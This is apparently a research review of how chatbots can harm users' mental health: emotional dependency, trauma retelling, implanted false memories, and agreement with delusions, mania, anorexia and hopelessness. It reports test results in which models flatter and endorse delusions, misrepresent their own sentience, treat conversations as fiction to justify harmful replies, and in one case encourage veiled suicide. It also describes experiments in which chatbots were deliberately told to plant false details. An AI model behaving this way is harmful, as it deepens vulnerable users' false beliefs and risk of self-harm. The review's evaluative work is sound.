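These averages come mostly from people with other company. More than half of the participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues were married or in a relationship. A housebound widower who would otherwise speak to nobody all day has little human contact for a chatbot to displace. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites evidence that AI companions can relieve loneliness in the moment and are useful to isolated people, but also that heavy, emotionally dependent use can make loneliness worse, particularly for people without much human support. The people with the most to gain may therefore also be at the most risk, and a rule that kept them away from AI companions would remove the relief along with the harm.

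People also depend on glasses, insulin and their spouses, and this isn't usually considered a problem. Relying on something is a problem if it does more harm than good, or if it may suddenly disappear. A chatbot that helps someone through bad evenings for years could do more good than harm, but relying on it is still risky because a company can change or retire a model that its users have grown attached to.

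The objection also reveals a weakness in the clinical comparison. A therapist tries to become unnecessary partly because therapy is expensive and other patients are waiting. If help is cheap and unlimited, there is less reason to insist that anyone stop using it. The remaining reason, given in the definition, is that a person may lose skills and relationships she would want to keep. Daily use of the chatbot therefore matters less than whether she can still make decisions without it and keeps in touch with family and friends.

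Developers can train a chatbot to support this. After helping a man write to his landlord, it could suggest that he draft the next letter himself and bring it back for comments. If he has argued with his brother, it could ask who else knows about it, and a week later ask whether they have spoken. Some users would find this irritating, and a person with nobody to call might find it cruel. Participants in Kirk's trial grew to like the colder versions more over the month, so an initial dislike of a less intimate chatbot may not last. But none of these trials tested whether such suggestions lead users to rely more on other people.

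### What companies measure

OpenAI's classifiers in the study by Phang and colleagues search the text of conversations for signs of dependence, such as seeking emotional validation from the model. They can process millions of conversations without anyone reading them, but they make mistakes. The version used in the trial flagged a whole conversation if it flagged any one message, so long conversations produce more false alarms, just as long checklists of side effects do. A classifier that wrongly flags one message in 100 would flag about 40% of harmless conversations with 50 messages, and people who talk at length would look more dependent than they are. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this and include an analysis that adjusts for it.

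In October 2025 OpenAI began to publish results on *emotional reliance*, by which it roughly meant an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened attachment, which would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported that month. It said that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired reply in 97% of difficult test conversations about reliance, up from 50%. It also said it would add the subject to its standard safety tests for new models.

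Testing a chatbot's replies is worthwhile because encouraging exclusive attachment is wrong whether or not the user becomes dependent. But better replies don't necessarily make users less dependent. Conversation logs rarely show whether someone has stopped seeing friends, and the most dependent users may never mention it.

A company could ask users directly about dependency. Several of the Dutch questionnaire's items, such as "I need advice from my therapist when I have to make a decision," would work with "therapist" changed to "chatbot." Volunteers could answer a few of these every month, along with a question about how often they had confided in another person. The company would still need a control group of people who used the chatbot less.

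## Harmful techniques and implanted memories

Rumination, reassurance seeking and dependency can develop from ordinary, well-meant conversation. Other harms come from specific techniques that therapists once had good reasons to try. A chatbot might use one of these techniques because it resembles good listening, or because a user asks for it.

### Lilienfeld's list

In 2007 the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld published a provisional list of potentially harmful therapies. He looked for lasting harm that more than one research group had found, although the evidence for some treatments came from case reports instead of trials. The list included DARE, in which police officers warn schoolchildren about drugs; Scared Straight, in which prison inmates try to frighten young offenders out of crime; boot camps for badly behaved teenagers; and counselling for ordinary grief. It also included two treatments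 that a therapist can deliver by talking: debriefing after a trauma, and the recovery of supposedly lost memories.

Williams, Botanov and colleagues (2021), in *Potentially harmful therapies*, re-examined the evidence from more than 70 reports. They checked whether researchers had reported their statistics correctly, whether the studies were large enough, and whether significant results appeared suspiciously often for studies of that size. They also tested whether the data supported harm more strongly than benefit or no effect. Most of these measures gave ambiguous results. Statistical errors were rare, but the team wrote in *Some Psychological Interventions Are More Harmful Than Helpful* (Scientific American) that fewer than a fifth of the results included enough detail to be checked.

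According to the University of Kansas' *Study weighs evidence of psychological treatments deemed 'harmful'*, debriefing and Scared Straight looked more likely to harm than to help. Harm from DARE and grief counselling looked unlikely, and there was too little data to judge boot camps. The team also complained that most studies compared a therapy only with no treatment, which can make it look more effective than it is. However, comparing a therapy with no treatment is the right way to find out whether it causes harm.

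A chatbot could conduct debriefing or memory recovery, because both need only words. It can't run a boot camp or take a teenager to visit a prison, though a worried parent could ask it to help plan either.

### One session after a trauma

Jeffrey Mitchell described critical incident stress debriefing in 1983 as a way to help emergency workers. The leader explains the purpose of the session and asks participants what happened and what their first thoughts were. Participants then go over the event and their emotions in detail, describe their symptoms, learn about stress and how to cope with it, and hear where to find more help. Supporters hoped that talking early would prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and the practice spread far beyond emergency workers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, one company in Atlanta sent therapists to 200 firms, according to Scientific American's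 *Psychotherapy on Trial*.

Trials with injured patients gave worrying results. Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997), in *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, randomly assigned 133 adults with burns to one debriefing, alone or with a partner, or to no treatment. Thirteen months later, 16 of the debriefed patients (26%) had PTSD, compared with four of the others (9%). But the debriefed group had started out with more severe burns and higher distress scores, and both predicted a worse outcome. Even with random assignment, chance can leave groups this small unequal. The difference in PTSD rests on few cases, and the unequal start probably explains some of it.

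Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000), in *Psychological debriefing for road traffic accident victims*, followed people who had been in hospital after a crash. At four months, debriefing seemed ineffective but not harmful. At three years, the debriefed patients had more psychiatric symptoms, anxiety as passengers, pain and financial problems than those who had not been debriefed. A single conversation is unlikely to cause financial problems, so the groups may also have differed from the start. Such differences are less likely to explain another result, which compares people with similar early symptoms. Among patients who at first had many intrusive memories and avoided reminders of the crash, only those who got no debriefing recovered.

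A 2002 Cochrane review of the available trials concluded that a single debriefing session did not prevent PTSD and that compulsory debriefing should stop. Mitchell had designed his method for groups of emergency workers, while these trials gave it to injured people individually. This limits what the trials can show about emergency workers, but it makes them more relevant to chatbots, which also usually talk to one person at a time.

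### Why retelling might do harm

Researchers have proposed several explanations. Describing the worst moments may agitate an already agitated person so much that the brain stores the memory badly. The session may leave people feeling that they coped poorly. Or the lesson about symptoms may draw their attention to reactions they would not otherwise have noticed, which critics described as turning heroes into patients. This idea resembles the prevalence inflation hypothesis about mental health lessons in schools.

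Sijbrandij, Olff and colleagues (2006), in *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma*, tried to separate these explanations. They randomly assigned 236 adults in Amsterdam who had recently survived an assault or accident to emotional debriefing, educational debriefing or no debriefing. The emotional session dwelt on feelings and left out the teaching, while the educational session left out the detailed emotional retelling. Six weeks later, PTSD symptoms on a 68-point scale averaged 14.4 after emotional debriefing, 11.9 after educational debriefing and 10.5 with neither. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance, and by six months all three averages were close to 10.

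The harm appeared among people who were highly aroused at the start, meaning they had at least two symptoms such as poor sleep or being easily startled. Six weeks after emotional debriefing, they had more PTSD symptoms than similar people who had no session (p = 0.005). Educational debriefing had no such effect. This suggests that the emotional retelling caused the harm, although people in the educational group also described the facts of the event, and some may have become emotional as they did.

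Only 59 people across three groups were in this highly aroused category, and the effect had disappeared by six months. Sijbrandij and colleagues also found no extra harm in people with many intrusive memories or much avoidance, although such patients did badly in Mayou's trial. In both trials, debriefing was riskiest for people who were already very distressed, but the kind of distress that mattered was different.

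These findings don't rule out talking about a trauma. Patients in prolonged exposure also relive the event, but they do so over several sessions, after preparation, and to treat a disorder that has already developed. Sijbrandij and colleagues recommended offering early treatment, consisting of several sessions of cognitive therapy or CBT, only to people who already had an acute disorder.

### A chatbot as debriefer

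A chatbot is unlikely to propose a critical incident stress debriefing, but it could still carry out the part that seems to do the damage, because that part looks much like good listening. Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot two nights after a stranger attacked her. She can't sleep and jumps at every noise, so she already has two symptoms of high arousal. If the chatbot expresses sympathy, asks her to describe the attack, and then asks how each moment felt, it has reproduced the emotional stage of a debriefing, even though no one chose to hold one.

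A better reply would ask whether she is hurt or still in danger, tell her that sleeplessness and jumpiness are common after an attack and usually fade, and ask whether someone could stay with her. If she wants to describe what happened, the chatbot should let her, and let her stop when she wants to. The trials tested sessions that a professional scheduled and led, so they are weak evidence against a conversation that she starts and controls. But a debriefing ended within about an hour, and she could retell the attack to a chatbot all night.

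Language models made poor exposure therapists because they interrupted to calm people down, but that habit could protect someone this recently traumatised. I therefore expect a cautious general-purpose chatbot to do less of this harm than an eager debriefer, and a companion chatbot that keeps asking about feelings to do more.

There is no direct evidence on whether chatbots press trauma survivors for painful details. The nearest test, *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), concerns people whose abusers use technology against them, for instance by tracking their phones. The models' replies showed knowledge of the subject, but many left out critical information or safety warnings. With carefully written prompts, general-purpose models gave replies about as good as those of models built for survivors of partner violence. But the researchers were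 grading advice, so their results can't show whether a chatbot would press for details. A small study could test this by sending models several hundred messages in the voice of people just after a trauma and counting the replies that ask for an emotional retelling.

### How therapy can create a memory

Recovered-memory therapy assumes that the mind buries traumatic memories and that a therapist can bring them back with techniques such as hypnosis, dream interpretation or guided imagining. *Psychotherapy on Trial* reports that in surveys from the 1990s, about a quarter of therapists with doctorates regularly used at least two such techniques. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* recounts the case of Sheri Storm, who after months of therapy remembered her father sexually abusing her and forcing her to take part in satanic rituals. She eventually realised that none of it had happened.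 Other patients of the same therapist had remembered similar things.

Abuse is common, and people sometimes go years without thinking about it, so a memory isn't false just because it came back late. But these techniques can produce a convincing memory whether or not any abuse happened.

An implanted memory can start with a question that assumes the event happened, such as "How old were you when he first came into your room?" In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people who had watched a film of a car crash gave different estimates of the speed depending on whether the question used "hit", "collided" or another verb. If the therapist then asks the patient to picture the room, the patient forms an image she didn't have before. Imagining an event makes people more confident that it happened, which psychologists call imagination inflation. By the next session the image feels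 familiar, and she can easily mistake that familiarity for remembering. A therapist who is sure that her symptoms point to abuse gives her a reason to stop doubting the memory.

Researchers have implanted memories of whole events this way. In the "Lost in the Mall" experiment, Loftus and a colleague persuaded a quarter of their participants that they had once been lost in a shopping centre as children. In a larger replication, the figure was 35%. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) summarises an analysis of 423 people from eight such studies, in which 30.4% formed a false memory and another 23% partly accepted the event. The rate of false memories rose to 46.1% when researchers included details from the person's own life, had them imagine the event, and showed no photograph of it. Getting lost is much more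 ordinary than satanic abuse, so these rates don't carry over directly to therapy. But patients in therapy may hear suggestions for months from someone they trust.

Former patients describe something similar. *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse*, a review of people who later withdrew their claims, found that many remembered a therapist suggesting both the abuse and its repression. These people are a selected group, and their accounts of therapy also depend on memory. The techniques are still in use. *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs in unconscious repression and dissociative amnesia* cites a survey in which 48% of about 90 respondents had used a hypnotic technique to recover memories and 38% had used dream interpretation. Few respondents doubted that the memories were authentic.

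### False memories from chatbots

The first well-known test of whether a chatbot could implant false memories was a 2024 experiment by Chan and colleagues, including Loftus. Two hundred people watched a silent video of an armed robbery. Most then answered 25 questions about it, five of them misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Some people answered in a survey, some to a chatbot that read out a script, and some to a chatbot that also commented on their answers. The researchers had instructed the commenting chatbot to agree with people and reinforce what they said. A control group skipped these questions. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people in each group later accepted.

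| Group | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not clearly do more harm than the survey, so the agreement and elaboration seem to matter more than the chat format. The gap between the agreeing chatbot and the control group shrank over the week from about 26 percentage points to 16, because the control group's memories got worse on their own. The experiment shows that a chatbot can distort memory when researchers write the false questions and instruct it to agree, but not whether chatbots do this by default.

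Later work by some of the same researchers has a similar limit. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article, and some then discussed it with a chatbot that slipped in false details. Those who talked to the chatbot had more false recollections than those who read a misleading summary. But this chatbot was deliberately dishonest. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* also points out that the researchers tested memory immediately, on material with no personal meaning for the participants.

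*Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing unprompted behaviour. In the study, 28 people watched a silent 36-second video of a robbery, then wrote a witness statement with help from GPT-4, which was already an old model. Fifteen of them used a version instructed to ask open questions and avoid leading ones, following a protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. The other 13 used GPT-4 as it normally behaves.

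Ordinary GPT-4 did add details to people's accounts, including sounds. It also raised a new possibility about one man's witness statement by asking, "Was there an accomplice acting as a lookout for the intruder?" Participants usually noticed additions that were plainly wrong, such as the sound. They were less sure about the number of people or the colour of their clothes, and tended to blame their own memory. One participant said that if you start in a wrong direction, the chatbot "will let you go further down the road".

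An hour later, however, both groups scored about 24 out of 50 on a test of what had happened. The main difference was in how well people judged their own memories. With the interview protocol, people who felt they understood the event clearly also tended to remember it better (a correlation of 0.55). With ordinary GPT-4, people who felt clear about the event tended to rate the chatbot as accurate (a correlation of 0.66). The groups were tiny, and because everyone used a chatbot, the study can't show whether GPT-4 made anyone's memory worse than it would have been without one.

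Some evidence also favours chatbots. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (2025), Sun, Pang and colleagues had either ChatGPT or untrained adults question 78 children aged six to eight about a video showing behaviour that could be mistaken for abuse. A researcher put ChatGPT's questions to the children. ChatGPT and the adults asked the same proportion of recommended questions, such as "Tell me what happened". ChatGPT drew out less false information overall because it asked fewer questions, but no less per question. A chatbot that ends every reply with another question would lose that advantage in a long conversation.

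The same study's interviewing guide lists "That must have hurt" as a suggestive remark because it supplies a feeling that the child hasn't mentioned. Chatbots often make similar sympathetic remarks. These are harmless when the event is certain, but when a user is unsure whether anything happened, "That must have been terrifying" implies that it did.

A chatbot's stored memory could add to the problem. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical man who relies on a chatbot to remember his life, so that its errors become part of his own recollection. In a real case, a chatbot might suggest in March that a user's dislike of closed doors "may go back to childhood", save this as a fact about him, and mention it in June as something he said. He may not be able to tell that the idea came from the chatbot. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that people misremember which ideas and texts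 they produced with AI and which they produced alone, though the experiment concerned solutions to practical problems, not childhood memories.

### Grateful participants

A person with a false memory believes she has discovered the truth, and may well thank whoever helped her. Gratitude is also poor evidence of benefit in less dramatic cases. In the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, counsellors befriended boys and their families for years, helped with schoolwork and arranged summer camps. When the criminologist Joan McCord traced the participants about thirty years later, roughly two-thirds of the treated men who replied said the programme had helped them. But the treated men as a group had done worse than the untreated men.

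The men may have been sensible and sincere, but none of them could compare his life with the one he would have had without a counsellor. Natural recovery after a trauma misleads people in the same way. In Sijbrandij's trial, the average PTSD score of people who had no debriefing fell from 17.7 to 9.6 in about six months. Someone who improved at that rate after a debriefing, or after a week of talking to a chatbot, would have good reason to think it had helped. High user ratings are therefore no more reassuring here than they are about rumination.

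The study is weaker evidence about what harms people. *No pain, no gain revisited* describes one explanation, that the boys copied and encouraged each other's bad behaviour at the camps. If so, the harm came from the other boys, and a chatbot that talks to one person at a time wouldn't cause it.

### When a user asks for it

One reason for optimism is that current models learned from text that includes the guidelines against debriefing and decades of criticism of recovered-memory therapy. If a user asks whether hypnosis can uncover forgotten abuse, a good model will probably warn about false memories. That would be an improvement on a therapist who trained in 1990 and has not kept up with the research. A model also lacks a therapist's possible attachment to a favourite theory or a reputation built on a technique.

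But a model that warns about a technique when the user names it may not do so when the user describes it in other words. A man might write, "I've always hated my uncle's house. Help me relax, then take me through it room by room until I find out what he did." He has asked for guided imagining and assumed that his uncle did something, all without mentioning hypnosis or repression. Popular opinion probably supports him, since surveys in several countries find that most people think the mind can repress traumatic memories. A sycophantic chatbot would tend to go along with him, and on a companion platform he could create a regression therapist who never breaks character.

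Instructions to the model reduce this risk but do not remove it. In the study of technology-facilitated abuse, neither specialised models nor the researchers' prompts reliably produced refusals to adversarial questions. Something like the uncle case may already have happened. In 2025 a woman said that her former husband, who had come to believe a number of strange things, credited AI with bringing back a buried childhood memory in which his babysitter tried to drown him, but nobody outside that conversation knows whether he or the AI first mentioned the babysitter.

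A chatbot could tell the man that people dislike houses for many reasons, that imagining a scene can make it feel like a memory, and that it can't find out what happened. It could then ask an open question about what he does remember, and suggest that he write this down before discussing it with anyone. This response would avoid both helping him search for memories and dismissing him.

I expect chatbots to use discredited memory techniques fairly readily when a user asks for them, but otherwise less often than therapists did in the 1990s. Researchers could test this by adapting *OP-Bench* (2026), which includes questions that test whether a chatbot plays along when users refer to shared memories that never existed. In the adapted version, a simulated user would describe a vague suspicion about their childhood, and the researchers would count how often the chatbot adds a person, place or act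 that the user never mentioned.

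## Agreement with delusions and other false beliefs

A chatbot that leads a man through his uncle's house in search of abuse is already treating his suspicion as true. Therapists face a harder version of this problem with delusions, which are beliefs that persist despite clear evidence against them. Their usual rule is to acknowledge the feeling behind a delusion without endorsing the belief or bluntly attacking it.

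### Neither agreeing nor arguing

Suppose a woman tells her therapist that the neighbours listen to her through the smoke alarm. If he praises her for being careful, he is agreeing with the delusion. If he calls the belief nonsense, she will probably defend it, and may decide that he is working with the neighbours. He could instead say that it must be exhausting to feel overheard at home, but that he doesn't think the neighbours are listening, and ask what she first noticed and how she has been sleeping. She may leave as convinced as before, but she will still have somebody to talk to who doesn't share the belief.

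The rule against arguing is practical. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, note that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, and cite a 2016 paper's advice that therapists resist the "negation reflex". The rule against agreeing rests on the view that a strongly held odd idea is more likely to become a delusion if others validate it uncritically instead of testing it against reality. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites cognitive models of psychosis for this view.

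A helper who goes along with a delusion *colludes* with it, usually out of kindness. The woman's husband might tape over the alarm so that she can sleep, and she may take the tape as proof that he believes her. In rare cases the helper comes to share the delusion, which psychiatrists call *folie à deux*, or shared delusional disorder. Typically one person falls ill first and draws in a close relative, and the two live largely cut off from everyone else. Treatment traditionally starts by separating them. The relative's belief often then fades, but the person who fell ill first usually needs further treatment.

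### A loop between user and model

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose that a chatbot can play the second person's part. In a hypothetical example, the woman tells a sycophantic chatbot that the alarm's light blinks while she is talking. It agrees that this is worth investigating and suggests keeping a log. By the weekend she has recorded sixty blinks. The light blinks once a minute, so anyone who watched it for an hour would record as many. When she pastes the log into the conversation, the chatbot's next reply draws on the sixty entries and on its own earlier remark that the blinking was worth investigating. It offers a theory of how the signal reaches the neighbours, which she hadn't thought of and which makes her more certain.

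This can happen because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, up to a limit called the context window. It picks up vocabulary, tone and assumptions from that text, which is usually what users want. Once most of the text treats surveillance as a fact, the model is likely to reply in the same way. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) point out in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that the original ChatGPT could use only about 3,000 words, so it soon lost the beginning of a long conversation. Some models can now use more than a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and several also carry memories from one conversation to the next.

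Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a person discussing a worrying event at work, with varying levels of paranoia. Another copy replied in one of six styles, from paranoid to inquisitive. Paranoia in either copy increased paranoia in the other. The loop can therefore occur between two copies of a model. But the researchers assigned some of the paranoia themselves, and a person might not respond as the first copy did.

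### Nineteen people's chat logs

Mehta and colleagues looked for the loop in real conversations. Nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots donated their logs, which contained 390,447 messages. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

The team then tried to predict each label from the messages before it. For a chatbot's message, the model has this form:

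log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + β₁ × (user's past delusional messages) + β₂ × (chatbot's past delusional messages)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Each past message's influence fades as the conversation continues, at a rate the researchers estimated. A matching equation predicts the user's messages. The table gives the average contribution of each kind of influence as a multiplier on the odds.

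| Influence | Average effect on the odds | Turns until half of one message's influence has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | × 3.0 | 2.5 |
| User on their own later messages | × 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Chatbot on user | × 1.5 | 0.8 |
| User on chatbot | × 1.3 | 0.5 |

A user's delusional message had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's own earlier statements contributed most to keeping the delusion going. If that is right, sycophancy is only part of the problem, because a chatbot that has called the blinking suspicious tends to stay consistent with that remark even if the woman has begun to doubt it.

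The result also suggests that opening a new conversation is the equivalent of separating two people who share a delusion. A relative still holds the delusion after leaving the house, but a chatbot without stored memory starts the new conversation without it. Nobody has tested whether this helps the user, and a memory feature could undo it by restoring the old premise.

These logs are weaker evidence of how a chatbot affects a person. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user from the equations made the predictions clearly worse, but an outside event could produce the same pattern. If a man hasn't slept for three nights, his messages may become more delusional hour by hour, and the chatbot's agreement will appear to predict a decline that sleeplessness is causing. Most participants also came from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, so the study can't show how often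 such conversations happen.

### Replies to a single message

A chatbot can also fail before any loop has formed. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 79 messages based on an interview that clinicians use to detect early psychosis, along with 79 ordinary ones. In August 2025 they entered all 158 into three versions of ChatGPT: the free one, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Auto. In blind ratings, clinicians judged each reply completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

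With the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic messages as for ordinary ones. The figure was 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5 Auto. A separate analysis of all three versions together gave 26 for the free one, so both numbers circulate. These odds ratios sound more extreme than the rates behind them. If 5% of replies to ordinary messages had fallen short, an odds ratio of 43 would mean that about 70% of replies to psychotic messages did, and a ratio of 9 would mean about 32%. Both rates would still be far too high. The free version's worse result matters more because people at risk of psychosis may be disproportionately poor, according to JAMA Network's summary of the study.

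The ratings do not show how the replies failed. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) lists four parts of a good response: recognising the symptom, not reinforcing it, treating it as urgent and offering sources of help. A reply could therefore get a low overall rating because it was bland and missed the symptom or because it encouraged the symptom, and only the second is collusion.

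### What a long conversation does

Nicholls and colleagues tested how models replied to the same messages after different amounts of conversation. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. Lee gradually became convinced that reality is a computer simulation, and the chatbot took the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. The team then gave five models new messages from Lee, with none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it as context. In one message he wanted to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he wanted to hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risk, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and from 0 to 3 for safety, such as questioning it or suggesting help.

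Some models became less safe with more conversation history. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history. GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer. With 50 turns of history, GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 and Claude's rose from 1.96 to 2.79. Both used Lee's earlier messages as evidence that he was unwell. GPT-5.2 also apologised for earlier replies as if they were its own, though another model had written them. When asked for a letter explaining the simulation to Lee's family, GPT-5.2 declined and instead drafted one in which he told them he was frightened and needed support.

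Gemini's replies show how a model can collude with a delusion while encouraging safe behaviour. It urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers because, it said, they protected his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. Like the husband's tape over the smoke alarm, this advice may prevent harm that night, but it confirms the belief, and Lee could stop the tablets as soon as he decided that Gemini had misunderstood the simulation. When the researchers revealed the test, Gemini described its mistakes accurately, so it had the relevant clinical knowledge but had failed to use it inside the story.

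Warmth did not explain the failures. GPT-4o was the least warm of the five models, and Claude was the warmest once it had the full history. Making a chatbot colder to prevent dependency would not necessarily make it less likely to endorse a delusion.

The study used one invented patient and usually one reply per condition. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also criticises it for testing only five models and for using a conversation that adapted to the chatbot's replies instead of following a controlled script. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations instead of inventing a patient. They took 589 excerpts, mostly of about 20 messages, from the logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. After each user message, they had a new model reply in place of the original chatbot. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether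 the reply showed any of 16 behaviours.

In this test, a longer message history made even a relatively safe model perform worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies, and in 41.1% when 350 earlier messages were added. The team also estimated that every 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, beyond the effect of similar statements the chatbot had already made.

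The studies started from different points, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the improvement in GPT-5.2. Lee's first 50 turns gave GPT-5.2 its first evidence that he was ill. The excerpts from real logs already contained about 20 messages, often with obvious warning signs, so further messages added less new evidence and had more opportunity to lead the model into agreement. A longer history may therefore improve a cautious model's responses at first and worsen them later. A study could check this by testing one model at 0, 20, 100 and 400 messages of the same conversation.

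### Which models agree most

The table shows Moore and colleagues' results for some of the 16 models they tested. For each column, the team chose excerpts relevant to that behaviour. The last row shows what the chatbots in the original conversations did.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented its own sentience | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
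| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |

The original replies in the last row are a misleading baseline, because the researchers picked excerpts in which the chatbot had behaved badly, and almost any new set of replies would look better. Most of those replies came from GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o endorsed delusions much less often when the team ran it again. That rerun is the fairer comparison, and GPT-5.4 still does far better. One score isn't enough to judge a model, since the small Qwen model seldom endorsed delusions but almost never discouraged self-harm.

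SIM-VAIL, an audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, found a similar ranking among older models. It tested two versions each of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and one version of Meta's Llama. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved best, with an average concern score of 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 10, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 did worst. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok.

Anthropic's own models had played the users and judged the replies, so the researchers repeated the audit of Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9. They didn't rerun the other chatbots this way, so the size of its lead remains uncertain, although a judge from OpenAI gave similar scores across the original conversations. Clinicians' ratings correlated at 0.49 with the automated judge's and at only 0.41 with each other's. The judge was therefore about as reliable as one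 clinician, but clinicians often disagree about which replies are concerning.

None of these studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. OpenAI's record suggests that newer models will endorse fewer delusions, but Grok's shows that a new model doesn't always bring that improvement. Moore and colleagues found that larger models and models that reason before replying weren't consistently safer. In its reasoning, one large Qwen model justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as fiction, and Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes did the same with Lee.

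That mistake should worry makers of companion chatbots most, because their products are designed for role-play. Mehta and colleagues report that some of the donated conversations seemed to begin as fiction and slowly turned into belief. The clinical rule therefore predicts that a companion that stays in character will collude more than a general-purpose chatbot, but none of these studies tested companion apps.

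Most of them didn't test ordinary apps either, but used the access that companies sell to developers, which leaves out features such as memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that researchers almost never test the interfaces people use. The study by Shen and colleagues is an exception, but it used single messages. The tests of long conversations could therefore understate the problem in apps that store a delusion from a conversation last month, or overstate it where a company has added safeguards to its app.

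### Mania, eating disorders and hopelessness

The same mechanism can strengthen beliefs that aren't psychotic, and these may be harder for a chatbot to recognise. A man entering a manic episode might sleep three hours a night, feel wonderful and want to remortgage his house to fund an invention. He might ask a chatbot for a business plan and a resignation letter. A chatbot that wrote both would be doing its usual job well, but each document would make the plan seem more real. A chatbot following the clinical rule would acknowledge his excitement, ask about his sleep and suggest that he show the figures to someone he trusts before he signs anything.

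In SIM-VAIL, chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and their replies also deteriorated fastest with these users. Shen and colleagues found that grandiose messages drew inappropriate replies more often than delusional ones, although this was an exploratory result. Lee's messages show why. When he claimed special powers over the simulation and the model had no history to go on, GPT-5.2 offered to help turn his mission into "a creative manifesto", which would have been a good answer to a novelist.

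Eating disorders present a similar difficulty. A woman with anorexia may believe that she will be safe and in control only if she loses five more kilograms. If she asks for a 900-calorie meal plan without mentioning this belief, a chatbot that supplies the plan still endorses the belief in practice. SIM-VAIL didn't include eating disorders, and Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, mention only early work with patient records suggesting that chatbots may have made some cases worse. The prediction for eating disorders therefore depends mostly on the mechanism.

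Hopelessness is both a feeling and a belief, and a sympathetic reply can easily endorse both. If a man writes that nothing will ever improve, "It makes sense that you feel hopeless" acknowledges how he feels, while "After all you've tried, it makes sense to give up" agrees with his conclusion. SIM-VAIL's chatbots did less badly with depressed users than with manic or psychotic ones, but when the simulated user presented suffering as admirable, their replies moved towards enabling self-harm. Nicholls and colleagues found a worse case, in which Lee described suicide in veiled language, as a kind of transformation, and Grok 4.1 Fast encouraged him. When the researchers generated five more replies to the same message, four also encouraged him.

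### Simulated patients and real illness

SIM-VAIL's simulated users were unusually difficult. The researchers instructed the model playing the user to look for messages likely to make the chatbot fail, and conversations could end once it did. That persistence may account for part of the rise in concern as conversations went on. Clinicians rated 80% of the simulated exchanges as broadly plausible or better, but they were judging excerpts, so their ratings don't establish that the simulated illnesses developed realistically over time. The audit is good evidence about which chatbots fail under pressure, but it can't provide a rate of failure in ordinary use. Because the users were simulated, it also can't show whether a chatbot's replies make patients more ill.

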